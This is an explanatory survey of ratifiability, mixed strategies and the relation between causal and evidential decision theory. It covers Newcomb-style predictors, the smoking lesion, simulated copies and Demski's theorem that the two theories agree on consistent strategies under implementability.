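The two acts have equal value when 150p = 100, so p = 2/3 and each act is worth −33⅓. At any other p the agent would prefer one act to the other, so the 2/3 mixture is the only ratifiable choice. The same p results if the demon simply tries to do the most harm. It inflicts 50p on average by forecasting act 1 and 100(1 − p) by forecasting act 2. These are equal at p = 2/3, so the demon cannot do better by favouring either forecast.

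Skyrms excludes mixed strategies from his version and warns in a note against taking them for granted. Randomising might itself lower the agent's utility, or the demon might foresee that the agent will randomise, or even foresee the outcome of the draw.

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, is more confident about relying on mixed strategies. Zero-sum games also need them to have a solution, and he thinks this is no more a defect in causal decision theory (CDT) than in game theory. His rule is to choose the ratifiable option with the highest causal utility by the agent's present beliefs. If no option is ratifiable, he regards the problem as pathological and accepts that CDT gives no advice. He assumes throughout that a predictor can foresee the mixture but not the outcome of the draw.

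Reed Richter had based an objection on a game for two partners who expect to choose alike. Each receives 10 if both choose the first option, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if both choose the second. Richter thought the first option was obviously the sensible choice, but it is not ratifiable, because a player sure that the partner will take it would rather take the second and collect 100. Harper replies with a mixed strategy in which both partners choose the first option with probability x. The first option is then worth 100 − 90x and the second 1,100x − 1,000. They are equal at x ≈ 0.9244, where each is worth about 16.8, more than the 10 each partner gets when both take the first option for certain. But this assumes that the partners' draws are independent; if their draws always matched, the same mixture would be worth about −66.

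### Weak ratification and the cost of randomising

Against the mean demon, an agent that knows it has adopted the 2/3 mixture rates every other mixture just as highly, including doing act 1 for certain or tossing a fair coin, but an agent that knows it has adopted any other mixture wants to change it. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls such a strategy "uniquely but weakly self-ratifying" and finds this strange. It is hard to see why an agent must choose this mixture when, by its own estimate, the others are equally good.

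The puzzle can arise without an opponent. Gibbard imagines a gene that makes smoking cause cancer and also makes its carriers reckless enough to smoke. People who smoke learn that smoking is dangerous for them, and those who abstain learn that it would have been safe. If a person chooses a chance of smoking, and the probability that they have the gene rises continuously with that chance, then smoking and abstaining are equally attractive at some intermediate chance.

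Gibbard tentatively suggests that in a game, nobody may need to randomise. Jane can just do A or do B. If Dick does not know which, and his probabilities for the two happen to equal those of the equilibrium mixture, he has no reason to change what he is doing. The equilibrium is then in the players' beliefs about each other. This does not help the smoker, and Gibbard wonders whether the smoker has any ideally rational choice. A more powerful reasoner could always look at the smoker's disposition, work out whether the gene is present, and act on that. He draws a comparison with two robots that can read each other's programs, one trying to jump on the same foot as the other and one trying to avoid it. However powerful the robots are, they cannot both predict each other in time.

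The mixture only ties with its alternatives, so any fee for randomising rules it out, as the merchant's fee did for Ahmed's coin. Against the mean demon, the mixture was the only ratifiable option, so a fee leaves the agent with none. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, credits Richter with discovering that such a cost can leave an agent without a ratifiable act. He adds that rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if players must pay to randomise, however little.

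Harper would set these cases aside as pathological. Halpern disagrees because randomising takes mental effort, and he notes that championship rock-paper-scissors players clearly do not choose uniformly at random. He would have the agent take the act that CDT rates best and accept the regret. Skyrms also allows that an agent that foresees having no ratifiable decision may as well take the act with the highest current expected utility.

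### Mixtures that are no evidence about the state

The demon's forecast depends on the odds that the agent adopts, but if the hidden state is a fact about the agent's body, the result of a coin toss may tell the agent nothing about it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, makes this point with Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case. An assassin must decide whether to shoot a tyrant. Shooting is worth 10 if it kills and −10 if it misses, and refraining is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people like him have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Seventy per cent of those with the lesion shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. The probability that he has the lesion is therefore 0.75 given that he shoots and 0.125 given that he refrains. Shooting is worth −5 to an assassin who knows that he will shoot and 7.5 to one who knows that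 he will refrain, so neither act is ratifiable.

Now he decides to choose by tossing a coin that has no connection with the lesion. The probability of a lesion stays at 0.3, so shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. If the probability of shooting is p, the mixture is worth 4p. He would therefore rather shoot outright, and no mixture is ratifiable either.

A theorem of Halpern's shows which assumption has failed. He proves that a ratifiable act always exists under two conditions. Randomising must be free, so that in each state a mixture of acts yields the same mixture of their outcomes. And for a mixture that selects *a* with probability α and *b* otherwise,

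P(s | mixture) = α · P(s | a) + (1 − α) · P(s | b)

In Murder Lesion, adopting a 0.6 chance of shooting would then have to raise the probability of having the lesion to 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. Shooting would have an expected value of zero, the same as refraining, so the mixture would be ratifiable. This dependence is plausible if the lesion affects how high a chance of shooting an assassin is willing to adopt, but not if he picks the odds for unrelated reasons. Halpern's equation also fails for a predictor that reacts to randomising itself.

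Joyce's account does not need the mixed act. He argues that an assassin who notices that he prefers to shoot has evidence that he will shoot, and therefore that he has the lesion, so he should revise his beliefs before acting on them. The revisions stop when the lesion has probability one half and the two acts are worth the same. The assassin's probability of shooting is then 0.6 if he has kept the original probabilities of a lesion given each act, or 0.4 if he has kept the original probabilities of shooting with and without a lesion. Joyce leans towards the second way of updating, but admits that he has no principled argument against the first. He permits the assassin to do either act once his beliefs have settled. The final probabilities measure how strongly the assassin is drawn to each act, and he need not use them to choose at random.

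### Deliberation that ends in a mixed decision

Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace describe a similar process of deliberation but treat its end point as a mixed decision that the agent can make without regret. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that this gives the mixture the wrong value if the predictor foresees the result of the draw. In his example, a game-show host foresees which of two boxes the contestant will open and puts $100 in the other. Anyone who opens box A gets an extra $10. Deliberation settles when the contestant gives opening A a probability of 11/20. The $100 is then in A with probability 9/20, and opening either box appears to be worth $55.

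If the host foresees only the odds, and places the money at random when they are exactly 11/20, the mixture is worth $55 and is ratifiable. But if he foresees the draw, a contestant who randomises never gets the $100. The mixture is then worth only 11/20 × $10 = $5.50, while opening either box without randomising appears to be worth $55. Plommer shows that every other mixture fails in the same way.

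He compares the mistake to betting on two brothers from an animal shelter, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. A bet that Tim is a cat is fair at even odds, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But someone who must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog, always loses. Averaging the values of the two bets ignores the connection between which bet is made and which one wins. In the causal graph, averaging the values of the acts is correct only if D screens off A from the state.

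Harper's argument still holds, because he assumed a predictor that cannot foresee the draw. Plommer tentatively keeps the beliefs in which deliberation ends. His reason, which he takes from Joyce, is that an agent confident that it maximises expected utility cannot consistently expect that it might do something it rates as worse. But he rejects Joyce's view that the agent may then also choose any mixture. Nothing is ratifiable against a result predictor, so he concludes that rational choice cannot require ratifiability.

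### Several ratifiable choices

A problem can also have too many ratifiable options. In Skyrms's Nice Demon, the agent receives 1 for act 1 or 2 for act 2 if the demon correctly predicted that act. An agent certain of choosing either act has no reason to switch, so both are ratifiable. If the agent is initially 90 per cent sure that the demon predicted act 1, the acts have expected payoffs of 0.9 and 0.2. An agent that keeps shifting towards the act with the higher expected payoff becomes certain of act 1 and receives 1, whereas an agent certain of act 2 would receive 2.

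Harper's rule also depends on where the agent starts. He discusses a shell game of Skyrms's in which a predictor has hidden money under three shells:

| | Foresaw shell 1 | Foresaw shell 2 | Foresaw shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure choice, and it is worth ten cents. Taking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable and is worth about $73. Harper's rule favours this mixture unless the agent begins more than 99.86 per cent sure that the predictor foresaw shell 1. Above that level, an agent who follows the rule can end up with the ten cents.

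Fixed-point decision theory (*FixDT*) removes this dependence on the starting point. The agent has a function b that takes any probabilities the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities that would be accurate if it adopted them. The agent must adopt a *fixed point*, meaning probabilities p for which b(p) = p, and must choose the one with the highest expected utility. With the Nice Demon, certainty of act 1 and certainty of act 2 are both fixed points, and FixDT selects act 2. If b is continuous, at least one fixed point exists.

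Choosing beliefs by their payoff looks like wishful thinking. Gibbard describes someone who has won prizes of $58 and $67 but can collect them only by stating the correct total. Being good at arithmetic, he can reasonably think "if I am going to conclude that the sum is $130, then it is $130", but this gives him no reason to answer $130. FixDT avoids this mistake as long as b returns the correct total, $125, whatever he believes. It is less clear whether b may treat the demon's past forecast as depending on the agent's present beliefs, and a causal decision theorist would not allow it.

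An agent may also be unable to discover its best fixed point. Suppose a news network publishes bank-run forecasts that influence depositors. Several forecasts might be accurate if published, and under FixDT the network would publish the one with the fewest runs. But if slightly more runs than that number occur each week, honest corrections will raise its forecasts, moving them away from the good fixed point and towards a worse one.

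### The best policy and the ratifiable choice

An agent testing for ratifiability compares options while holding fixed the evidence from one choice. The agent can instead compare whole policies, each with the consequences that would accompany it. Gibbard distinguishes two corresponding requirements on a strategy X in games. The standard one is that no alternative does better against the best reply to X. The other is that X does at least as well against the best reply to X as any Y does against the best reply to Y. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Under the second requirement, both should drive straight, each as though the other would see this and swerve.

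That objection is weaker if the other party responds to the policy. In Aaronson's rule for Newcomb's problem, if the agent one-boxes with probability p, the box is full with probability p. The best policy is therefore p = 1. But an agent that knows p still values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing, so only p = 0 is ratifiable, and it yields $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 from p = 1.

The conflict depends on the agent's being certain that it is the one in front of the boxes. In Neal's version with three simulations it could not be certain of that, and a single simulation is enough. If the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, then according to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, one-boxing is better by

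0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

even for a causal decision theorist, because the simulation's choice causes the box to be full or empty. The best policy, p = 1, is now ratifiable as well.

### The best-of-three problem

The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* describes a problem in which someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy may press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for each copy that presses. If all three press, it nets $997. But each copy knows that the other two will either both press or both not press, so its own press can never decide whether the agent gets the $1,000. CDT therefore advises each copy not to press, and the agent gets nothing.

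In the comments, one reader observed that CDT can ratify the best policy if the copies may randomise, and another worked through a version with a $5 prize. If each copy presses with probability p and draws independently, the expected value is

5 · [3p²(1 − p) + p³] − 3p = −3p + 15p² − 10p³

The slope of this curve is 3 · [10p(1 − p) − 1], which is zero when p(1 − p) = 0.1. The larger solution, p ≈ 0.887, gives the maximum of about $2.162, compared with $2 if all the copies are certain to press.

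A single copy's reasoning leads to the same equation. Its press decides the outcome only if exactly one of the others presses, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Pressing therefore gains it

5 · 2p(1 − p) − 1 = 10p(1 − p) − 1

on average, and at p ≈ 0.887 this is zero. The commenter at first concluded that a copy would then do better never to press, for $2.262, but another reader traced this to an arithmetic slip. The correct figure is $2.162 for any probability with which the copy presses, so the policy is ratifiable only in Gibbard's weak sense.

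Two other policies are ratifiable. At p ≈ 0.113 each copy is again indifferent, but the policy loses about 16 cents. At p = 0 pressing would waste a dollar, so each copy strictly prefers not to press and the agent gets nothing. Pressing for certain is not ratifiable, because if the other two copies press, a copy would rather save its dollar.

All of this requires random bits that are independent in each copy. If the copies draw their bits from the same seed, they all press or all refrain. The policy's value is then 2p, which is highest at p = 1, but no copy's press can be decisive, so only p = 0 is ratifiable. The original problem stipulates a deterministic agent, which rules out independent bits. If they were available there, the best policy would be to press with probability about 0.9995, which would earn less than a tenth of a cent more than pressing with certainty.

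### When the best policy is always ratifiable

The best policy leaves the copies indifferent. This is an instance of a theorem that, in a memoryless Cartesian environment, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy.

An agent following *updateless decision theory* (UDT) chooses the policy with the highest expected utility as judged before any observation. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), an agent that cannot tell which of several situations it is in gives each one a probability proportional to the number of times it can expect to face that situation. A *CDT+SIA policy* is one that the agent would ratify using those probabilities, meaning that each action the policy might select is at least as good as any alternative when the policy is held fixed at every other point.

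A *memoryless Cartesian environment* moves from state to state until it reaches a terminal state, which determines the agent's utility. In every other state, the agent makes an observation and acts, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. "Memoryless" means that the agent's action probabilities depend only on its current observation. "Cartesian" means that the environment responds to the agent only through its actions, so a predictor must be modelled as running copies of the agent. The agent makes a new random draw each time it acts, and the expected number of steps must be finite.

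To see why the theorem holds, suppose the agent makes one action slightly more likely after some observation. The policy's value changes in proportion to the gain from switching to that action at a single point, averaged using the SIA probabilities. If any switch had a positive average gain, the agent could improve the policy, so the policy would not be optimal. In the best-of-three problem, the slope of the value curve is three times one copy's gain from pressing, because there are three copies.

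Cooper and colleagues credit the theorem for exact copies to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997). Its converse is false. Cooper and colleagues cite a later result that a policy is ratifiable in this sense exactly when no small shift towards any action increases its value to first order, and the policies p = 0 and p ≈ 0.113 also meet this condition. CDT+SIA gives no reason to prefer 0.887 to either of them, so the agent still has to compare whole policies.

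Cooper and colleagues extend the theorem to some agents that resemble the decision-maker without being copies. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

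F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The same probabilities would result if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as if she had a 6/7 chance of being one of the six simulations. Her ratifiable policies are then p = 0, p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. Of all policies, p ≈ 0.88 is the best and p ≈ 0.36 is the worst.

An exact model of this kind exists only if F is a polynomial that can be written with non-negative coefficients in the probabilities of the actions. Simulations can approximate any other continuous F arbitrarily closely, but they cannot do so for a discontinuous F, such as a rule that fills the box whenever p is at least one half. Cooper and colleagues show that for some discontinuous rules, the best policy is not ratifiable under any reasonable assignment of probabilities to being a simulation. They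 also show that the assumption of independent draws cannot be dropped.

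## When the chosen probabilities alone determine the action

Most favourable results about randomising assume independent draws. Demski expressed a similar assumption as a condition on causal graphs, called *implementability*, which requires that the agent's choice of a mixed strategy be the only direct influence on its action. He proved that under this condition and three others, CDT and EDT allow exactly the same mixed strategies.

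### The theorem and its proof

The four assumptions are:

- One graph for both theories. CDT and EDT face the same Bayesian network, with a decision node D for the mixed strategy and an action node A. A CDT agent reads the arrows as causes, while an EDT agent ignores their direction and uses only the probabilities.
- Exploration. The agent gives every action a probability of at least ε, and only actions with the highest expected utility may have more than ε.
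- Ratifiability. When the agent calculates expected utilities, it already knows which mixed strategy it will select.
- Implementability. A has no parent except D.

Demski includes the first assumption because he thinks informal comparisons often give CDT a causal model and EDT a set of probabilities without checking that the two are compatible. He suggests that an agent could get the self-knowledge in the third assumption by reasoning about its own source code, by knowing from experience how it behaves in such situations, or by using a decision rule that searches for a strategy the agent would still select after learning that it had done so.

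A mixed strategy *d* is consistent for a decision theory if an agent that uses the theory and knows it has selected *d* rates as best every action to which *d* gives probability above ε. The theorem is that CDT and EDT have the same consistent strategies.

To prove it, let *x* stand for the values of all the variables other than D that are not downstream of A. They include everything upstream, such as the agent's temperament. Since D is the only parent of A, the table for A contains just d(a), the probability that *d* gives to action *a*. The product rule for Bayesian networks then gives

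P(x, a | d) = P(x | d) · d(a)

Exploration ensures that d(a) is above zero, so we can divide by it:

P(x | a, d) = P(x | d)

At this step D screens off A from everything upstream. An EDT agent that knows *d* learns nothing about *x* by conditioning on its action. A CDT agent deletes the table for A and puts *a* in its place, which also leaves P(x | d). Any variables downstream of A keep the same tables in both calculations, so for every action

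E(U | a, d) = E(U | do(a), d)

where U is the agent's utility. Both theories therefore rank the actions in the same order at every *d*, and the same strategies are consistent.

If the agent did not know *d*, its action would be evidence about *d* and so about whatever influenced *d*. EDT would use that evidence and CDT would not. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a CDT agent and an EDT agent do the same thing. A problem like Skyrms's Nice Demon has several consistent strategies, and the two agents might settle on different ones.

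### One coin and three graphs

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem knows that it will take one box with probability one half. Its expectations depend on what the predictor knows and on how we draw the graph. In each graph below, F is the forecast, the box is full if F is "one box", and the money depends on A and F.

Let the agent draw its action from a random seed S, and let the predictor read the seed. One way to draw this makes the seed a parent of both the action and the forecast:

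D → A ← S → F

An EDT agent that conditions on taking one box infers that the seed selected one-boxing and that the box is therefore full. A CDT agent cuts the arrows into A and leaves the seed at even odds, so it assigns a probability of one half to the box being full, whatever it does. Implementability fails here because A has two parents.

We can instead treat the forecast as an effect of the action:

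D → A → F

The forecast still always matches the action, but now CDT also counts a full box among the consequences of one-boxing.

Finally, suppose the predictor knows only the mixture, and fills the box with the same probability as the agent's probability of one-boxing:

A ← D → F

If an agent knows D, its action gives it no evidence about the forecast, and the box is full with probability one half under either theory.

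| Graph | EDT: one box | EDT: both | CDT: one box | CDT: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D → A ← S → F | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| D → A → F | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| A ← D → F | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The half-and-half mixture is not ratifiable in any of these graphs, because one action always looks better than the other. If the predictor knows only the mixture, two-boxing looks $1,000 better at every mixture, so the agent lowers its probability of one-boxing until it reaches ε. With ε at 0.01, EDT and CDT agents then both one-box 1% of the time. If the forecast is a child of the action, both one-box 99% of the time. If the seed is a parent, EDT agents one-box 99% of the time and CDT agents 1%.

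The two graphs with a perfect forecast give identical probabilities for D, A and F, so redrawing the arrow doesn't change EDT's recommendation. The theories come to agree only because CDT's recommendation changes. Whether the redrawn graph is the right one for CDT is a separate dispute about causation.

When the predictor knows only the mixture, EDT can recommend two-boxing even though the forecast depends on the agent's choice of odds. Demski thinks people underestimate how often this happens. On his account, an EDT agent can regard something as correlated with its action only if it carries more information about the action than the agent already has. EDT therefore one-boxes against a perfect predictor but two-boxes against one that knows no more about the agent than the agent does. It also defects against a copy of itself if the copy draws separate random bits.

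### Approximate self-knowledge and continuous choice

When several actions tie, the theorem requires the agent to break the tie with exactly the probabilities it expected to use. An agent with its own tie-breaking rule may be unable to do this. Against Skyrms's mean demon, the acts tie only if the agent does act 1 with probability 2/3. An agent that settles every tie in favour of act 1 would then do act 1 for certain, so it has no consistent strategy. Demski raises this problem himself and admits that one could take it as an argument against ratifiability.

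He replies with a second version of the argument, for agents with a fixed, *continuous* choice rule. The rule turns the agent's beliefs into a mixed strategy, and small changes in belief make only small changes in the strategy. If one action is better than the rest by more than a small margin, the rule must select it. If its advantage is within that margin, the rule can shift gradually from one action to another.

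For instance, let the probability of act 1 against the mean demon rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 as its advantage over act 2 goes from −1 to 1. An agent that expects to do act 1 with probability p sees an advantage of −50p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 150p. A consistent p must satisfy

p = ½ + ½ · (100 − 150p)

which gives p ≈ 0.6645. A narrower margin brings p closer to 2/3.

Continuity guarantees that such a solution exists because, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from the set of mixed strategies to itself leaves at least one strategy unchanged. Continuity also lets Demski drop the exploration requirement. The choice rule has to follow the conditional expectations only where they are defined, and it still returns a strategy where they are undefined.

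In this version the agent need not know its strategy exactly. If its true strategy is *d\**, it may still consider another strategy *d* possible as long as, for every action *a*,

|ln d(a) − ln d\*(a)| ≤ δ

for some small δ. Any two strategies that the agent considers possible then give an action probabilities that differ by at most a factor of e^(2δ). The action can be only weak evidence about which strategy the agent adopted, and so only weak evidence about anything upstream.

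Weak evidence can still matter if the stakes are high. Suppose an agent thinks its probability of one-boxing is equally likely to be 0.505 or 0.495, and that the predictor fills the box only if it is 0.505. The probability of a full box is then 0.505 given one-boxing and 0.495 given two-boxing. EDT values one-boxing at $505,000 and two-boxing at $496,000, while CDT still prefers two-boxing by $1,000. If the two possible probabilities are 0.5005 and 0.4995, EDT is indifferent. If they are any closer to one half, EDT also prefers two-boxing.

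As δ approaches zero, so does the difference between the expected utilities that CDT and EDT assign to each action. This result is weaker than the original theorem, because the fixed points of a particular CDT rule need not be near those of a particular EDT rule. Demski claims only that one can construct rules for both theories that come as close as desired to any of the consistent strategies in the original theorem.

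### Beliefs in place of mixed strategies

Demski's third version doesn't use mixed strategies. He regards them as an artefact of the model, since an agent ends up taking a single action, and few agents first choose probabilities and then draw an action from them. Even for agents that do, he thinks implementability requires an absurd degree of trust in the draw.

The node D now stands for the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to take each action. Given that estimate, the agent takes the action that looks best. In Demski's example, Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and each can predict the other fairly well. If Alice notices that she is about to play rock, she worries that Bob has noticed too and will play paper, so she switches to scissors. The same worry applies to scissors, and she keeps switching until she runs out of time. She never uses a random device, but her incentives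 keep her from becoming certain of her move.

Alice's knowledge of D must be approximate, because requiring perfect self-knowledge could trap her in an endless loop. But approximate knowledge is now riskier than it was with a continuous choice rule. Her action depends on which option looks best, so a tiny change in her estimate can switch her to a different action. Her action may then show conclusively which side of a threshold her estimate was on.

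To prevent this from revealing anything about hidden causes, Demski assumes that the relationship between D and its parents is continuous. An agent might take one box exactly when its estimated probability of doing so is below one half. If some hidden trait is about as common among agents with estimates just below one half as among those with estimates just above, the agent learns almost nothing about the trait from its action. But if agents with the trait have an estimate of 0.5001 and agents without it have an estimate of 0.4999, the action reveals the trait with certainty. This remains true however close the two estimates are to one half, as long as they stay on opposite sides of it.

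In this version the choice rule itself is discontinuous, so the agent can again give an action probability zero, which leaves that action's conditional expected utility undefined. Demski says other remedies are available but does not supply one here.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Philosophers had already used a similar argument to defend EDT in a medical example. In the Alignment Forum's entry *Smoking Lesion*, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer. Among people with the lesion, and among those without it, smoking is not correlated with cancer. You would rather smoke than not, whether or not you get cancer. The case of the parasite and the kitten has the same structure, and the entry recommends a version with the parasite as less confusing.

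Suppose smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100. One person in five has the lesion, which always causes cancer and is its only cause. People with the lesion smoke with probability 0.9, and the rest with probability 0.1. The probability of having the lesion is then about 0.69 for smokers and 0.03 for non-smokers. EDT therefore values smoking at about −59 and abstaining at about −3. CDT instead values smoking 10 higher than abstaining, because smoking does not cause the lesion.

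The *tickle defence* is the claim that EDT does not advise against smoking here, because the agent has better evidence about the lesion than its own action. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a tickle as a reliable signal of the hidden state. If the lesion produces a distinctive craving, a person who feels the craving already knows they have the lesion. Smoking is then worth −90 to that person and abstaining −100, so EDT also recommends smoking.

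A hidden cause does not always produce a craving. Ellery Eells argued that a rational person still has a *metatickle*, which is knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can affect a rational person's action only through those beliefs and desires, and that the person believes this. On these assumptions, someone who knows what they believe and want learns nothing more about the lesion by acting. In Jeffrey's version, the relevant beliefs and desires are those the person has at the end of deliberation.

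Demski describes his proofs as versions of the tickle defence. The metatickle in his theorem is knowledge of D. A person who knows that their probability of smoking is 0.9 can infer that they have the lesion, and the result of the draw adds no further evidence about it. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* treats appeals to metatickles as a defence of EDT in its original form and the ratifiability requirement as a conservative revision of EDT. Demski combines the two by using ratifiability to guarantee the knowledge the defence needs.

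Huttegger finds that Eells and Jeffrey do not explain how deliberation produces the relevant beliefs, or how the final beliefs must relate to the initial ones. He also reports Skyrms's result that, even granting their assumptions, their view of deliberation does not reliably bring EDT and CDT into agreement. Huttegger gives up an assumption that all three shared and gets agreement in a wider range of cases. Conflicts remain only for agents who expect not to be fully effective, meaning that something may stop them from doing what they decided.

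### Robots that do not know what they want

Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* has a more basic complaint about the smoking lesion. If EDT advises against smoking, then EDT agents with the lesion will not smoke more than other EDT agents. But the problem says that people with the lesion do smoke more, so it cannot be describing a population of EDT agents. ("Steelman" here means the strongest version of an argument.)

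The post repairs the problem by introducing two equally common types of robot. Smoke-lovers gain 10 from smoking, while the others lose 1. Either type loses 100 if it is destroyed. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. A robot makes decisions using its real preferences, but the part of it that holds beliefs has no access to those preferences or to the decision as it is being made. This lack of introspection rules out a tickle defence.

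A smoke-lover that follows CDT smokes and gains 10. One that follows EDT sees smoking as evidence that it is a smoke-lover and will be destroyed. For this robot, the two options are equally good when

10 − 100 · P(smoke-lover | smokes) = −100 · P(smoke-lover | abstains)

or in other words when smoking raises the probability of being a smoke-lover by 0.1. If robots of the other type smoke only by exploration, with probability ε, this happens when smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5 times as often. Three in five smoking robots are then smoke-lovers, compared with about half of those that abstain. With ε at 0.01, a smoke-lover takes the pleasure it could have had in only 1.5 per cent of cases. If smoke-lovers smoked any more than this, EDT would tell them to stop.

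A reader of the post worked out the general solution and checked it by simulation. If smoke-lovers make up less than 90 per cent of all robots, they smoke only a little more than exploration requires. Above 90 per cent, a robot is already so likely to be a smoke-lover that smoking adds little evidence. Smoke-lovers therefore smoke more, up to the point where a robot that abstains has a 0.9 probability of being a smoke-lover. At 95 per cent, they smoke about 53 per cent of the time.

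Demski took the example to support the view that an agent goes wrong under EDT when it cannot condition on every input to its decision, and that CDT corrects the error by cutting the connections that the missing knowledge would have screened off. On this view, CDT and EDT would agree for an ideal agent, which could condition on every input. He admitted that these robots are badly designed, but he thought them a fair model of how people can be ignorant of their own values.

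Johannes Treutlein replied with payoffs that make CDT do badly instead. His smoke-lover does not mind being destroyed. It gains 10 by smoking if the hunter then destroys it, but ends up at −90 if it survives, because smoking makes it terribly sick. Robots of the other type lose 100 by smoking, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. A CDT smoke-lover that gives itself an even chance of being either type values smoking at

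0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would ever choose to smoke. If it smokes, it will therefore be destroyed, and smoking is worth 10.

Treutlein blames an inconsistency in the set-up. The robot considers that it may not be a smoke-lover, but it calculates with a smoke-lover's preferences even in that case. If it used each type's own preferences, its action would give it no information about which type it was. Another reader defended CDT's cautious recommendation, arguing that a robot with no access to its own preferences has good reason to fear that it is the other type. The robot could reasonably smoke if it noticed a warm feeling at the thought of smoking, but that feeling would be a tickle, which is evidence of its own preferences.

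Ratifiability helps with both sets of payoffs. In the hunter's original game, a smoke-lover prefers smoking by 10 whatever it learns about itself, so only smoking is ratifiable. In Treutlein's game, a smoke-lover that knows it will smoke also knows that it will be destroyed, and it has no reason to switch, so smoking is ratifiable. Abstaining can be ratifiable too, if it leaves the robot unsure of its type. CDT can therefore use what a choice reveals without treating the choice as a cause of the robot's type, but it may still choose the worse of two ratifiable options.

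The theorem does not cover these robots because they do not know their own mixed strategies. The version that replaces mixed strategies with beliefs does not cover them either, because two robots with identical beliefs can act differently, which makes their preferences a second parent of the action.

### Comparing actions or comparing mixtures

The agents in the theorem select a mixed strategy by comparing actions rather than mixed strategies. In the graph A ← D → F, which has the same payoffs as Aaronson's rule, an agent that compares mixed strategies prefers to one-box for certain, while an agent that knows its mixed strategy and compares actions moves towards two-boxing.

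If the predictor instead reads a temperament T that influences D, EDT and CDT again evaluate mixtures differently. EDT treats adopting a high p as evidence of a one-boxing temperament and a full box, while CDT holds the temperament fixed.

Demski acknowledges that comparing mixtures would invalidate his conclusion. He answers that an agent that knows its mixed strategy gives every other strategy probability zero and so cannot condition on any of the others. In a footnote he admits that he makes this argument too quickly. One reader objected that an EDT agent searching for the best strategy would ordinarily treat each candidate as evidence about the parents of D, whereas the theorem seemed to set D without conditioning on it.

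The argument is strongest against causal decision theorists, who rely on ratifiability to handle problems such as Murder Lesion. An evidentialist can reject the ratifiability requirement, compare mixtures before knowing which one to adopt, and still one-box.

### How much implementability assumes

Demski considers the objection that implementability covertly adds causal reasoning to EDT. An EDT agent does not use the causal arrows, so the condition can affect it only through the probabilities. For EDT, the condition means that once the agent knows its mixture, its action is independent of everything that is not downstream of the action. EDT still evaluates actions the same way, but the condition excludes every problem in which an upstream variable remains correlated with the action in a way EDT could exploit. When a predictor reads the seed, the excluded problem can be allowed again by redrawing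 the forecast as a child of the action. Only CDT has to adjust, by treating the forecast as an effect of the action, because EDT's probabilities stay the same.

An agent may also doubt that D is the only parent of its action, because there can be noise between deciding and acting. Noise is harmless if it is connected with the payoff only through the action. Suppose the agent's hand slips one time in a hundred, equally often whether the box is full or empty. The action then has a second parent, but an agent that knows its mixture still learns nothing about the box by acting. The proof therefore needs only that D screens off A from everything relevant that is not downstream of A, which is a weaker condition than implementability.

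Noise can make CDT and EDT disagree when the noise itself matters to the agent. Suppose pressing a button is worth 10, and a seizure, which has a value of −1,000 and always makes the agent press, occurs with probability 0.001. Under CDT, pressing has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9 and refraining has −1, so pressing is the better choice. Suppose also that an EDT agent knows it will press deliberately only as exploration, also with probability 0.001. About half of all presses then come from seizures, so under EDT pressing has an expected value of about −490 and refraining has 0. Refraining is therefore a consistent choice for EDT but not for CDT. Pressing is also consistent for EDT, because if the agent nearly always presses, few of its presses are due to seizures.

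CDT handles the button better, but it can lose useful information in other cases. Demski imagines a computer that has a safe shutdown mode and may have been damaged by a cosmic ray. A bizarre action would be good evidence of damage. A CDT agent that cuts the link between the action and its causes cannot use that evidence when it evaluates the action. The smoking lesion raises a similar problem if the lesion makes a person's hand reach for a cigarette after the decision. Eells's defence does not cover this case, because the lesion then bypasses the person's beliefs and desires.

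Some problems, such as *XOR blackmail*, do not fit the framework. In this problem, an honest and accurate predictor sends a letter demanding money if either a disaster has occurred or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. If the prediction is a child of the action, the letter is downstream of the action. But the agent reads the letter before acting, so the letter is also upstream, and a Bayesian network does not allow such a loop. In a later note, Demski wrote that this case had made him much less optimistic about the general thrust of his argument. It seems clear that paying does not prevent the disaster, yet an EDT agent could not learn this by experiment.

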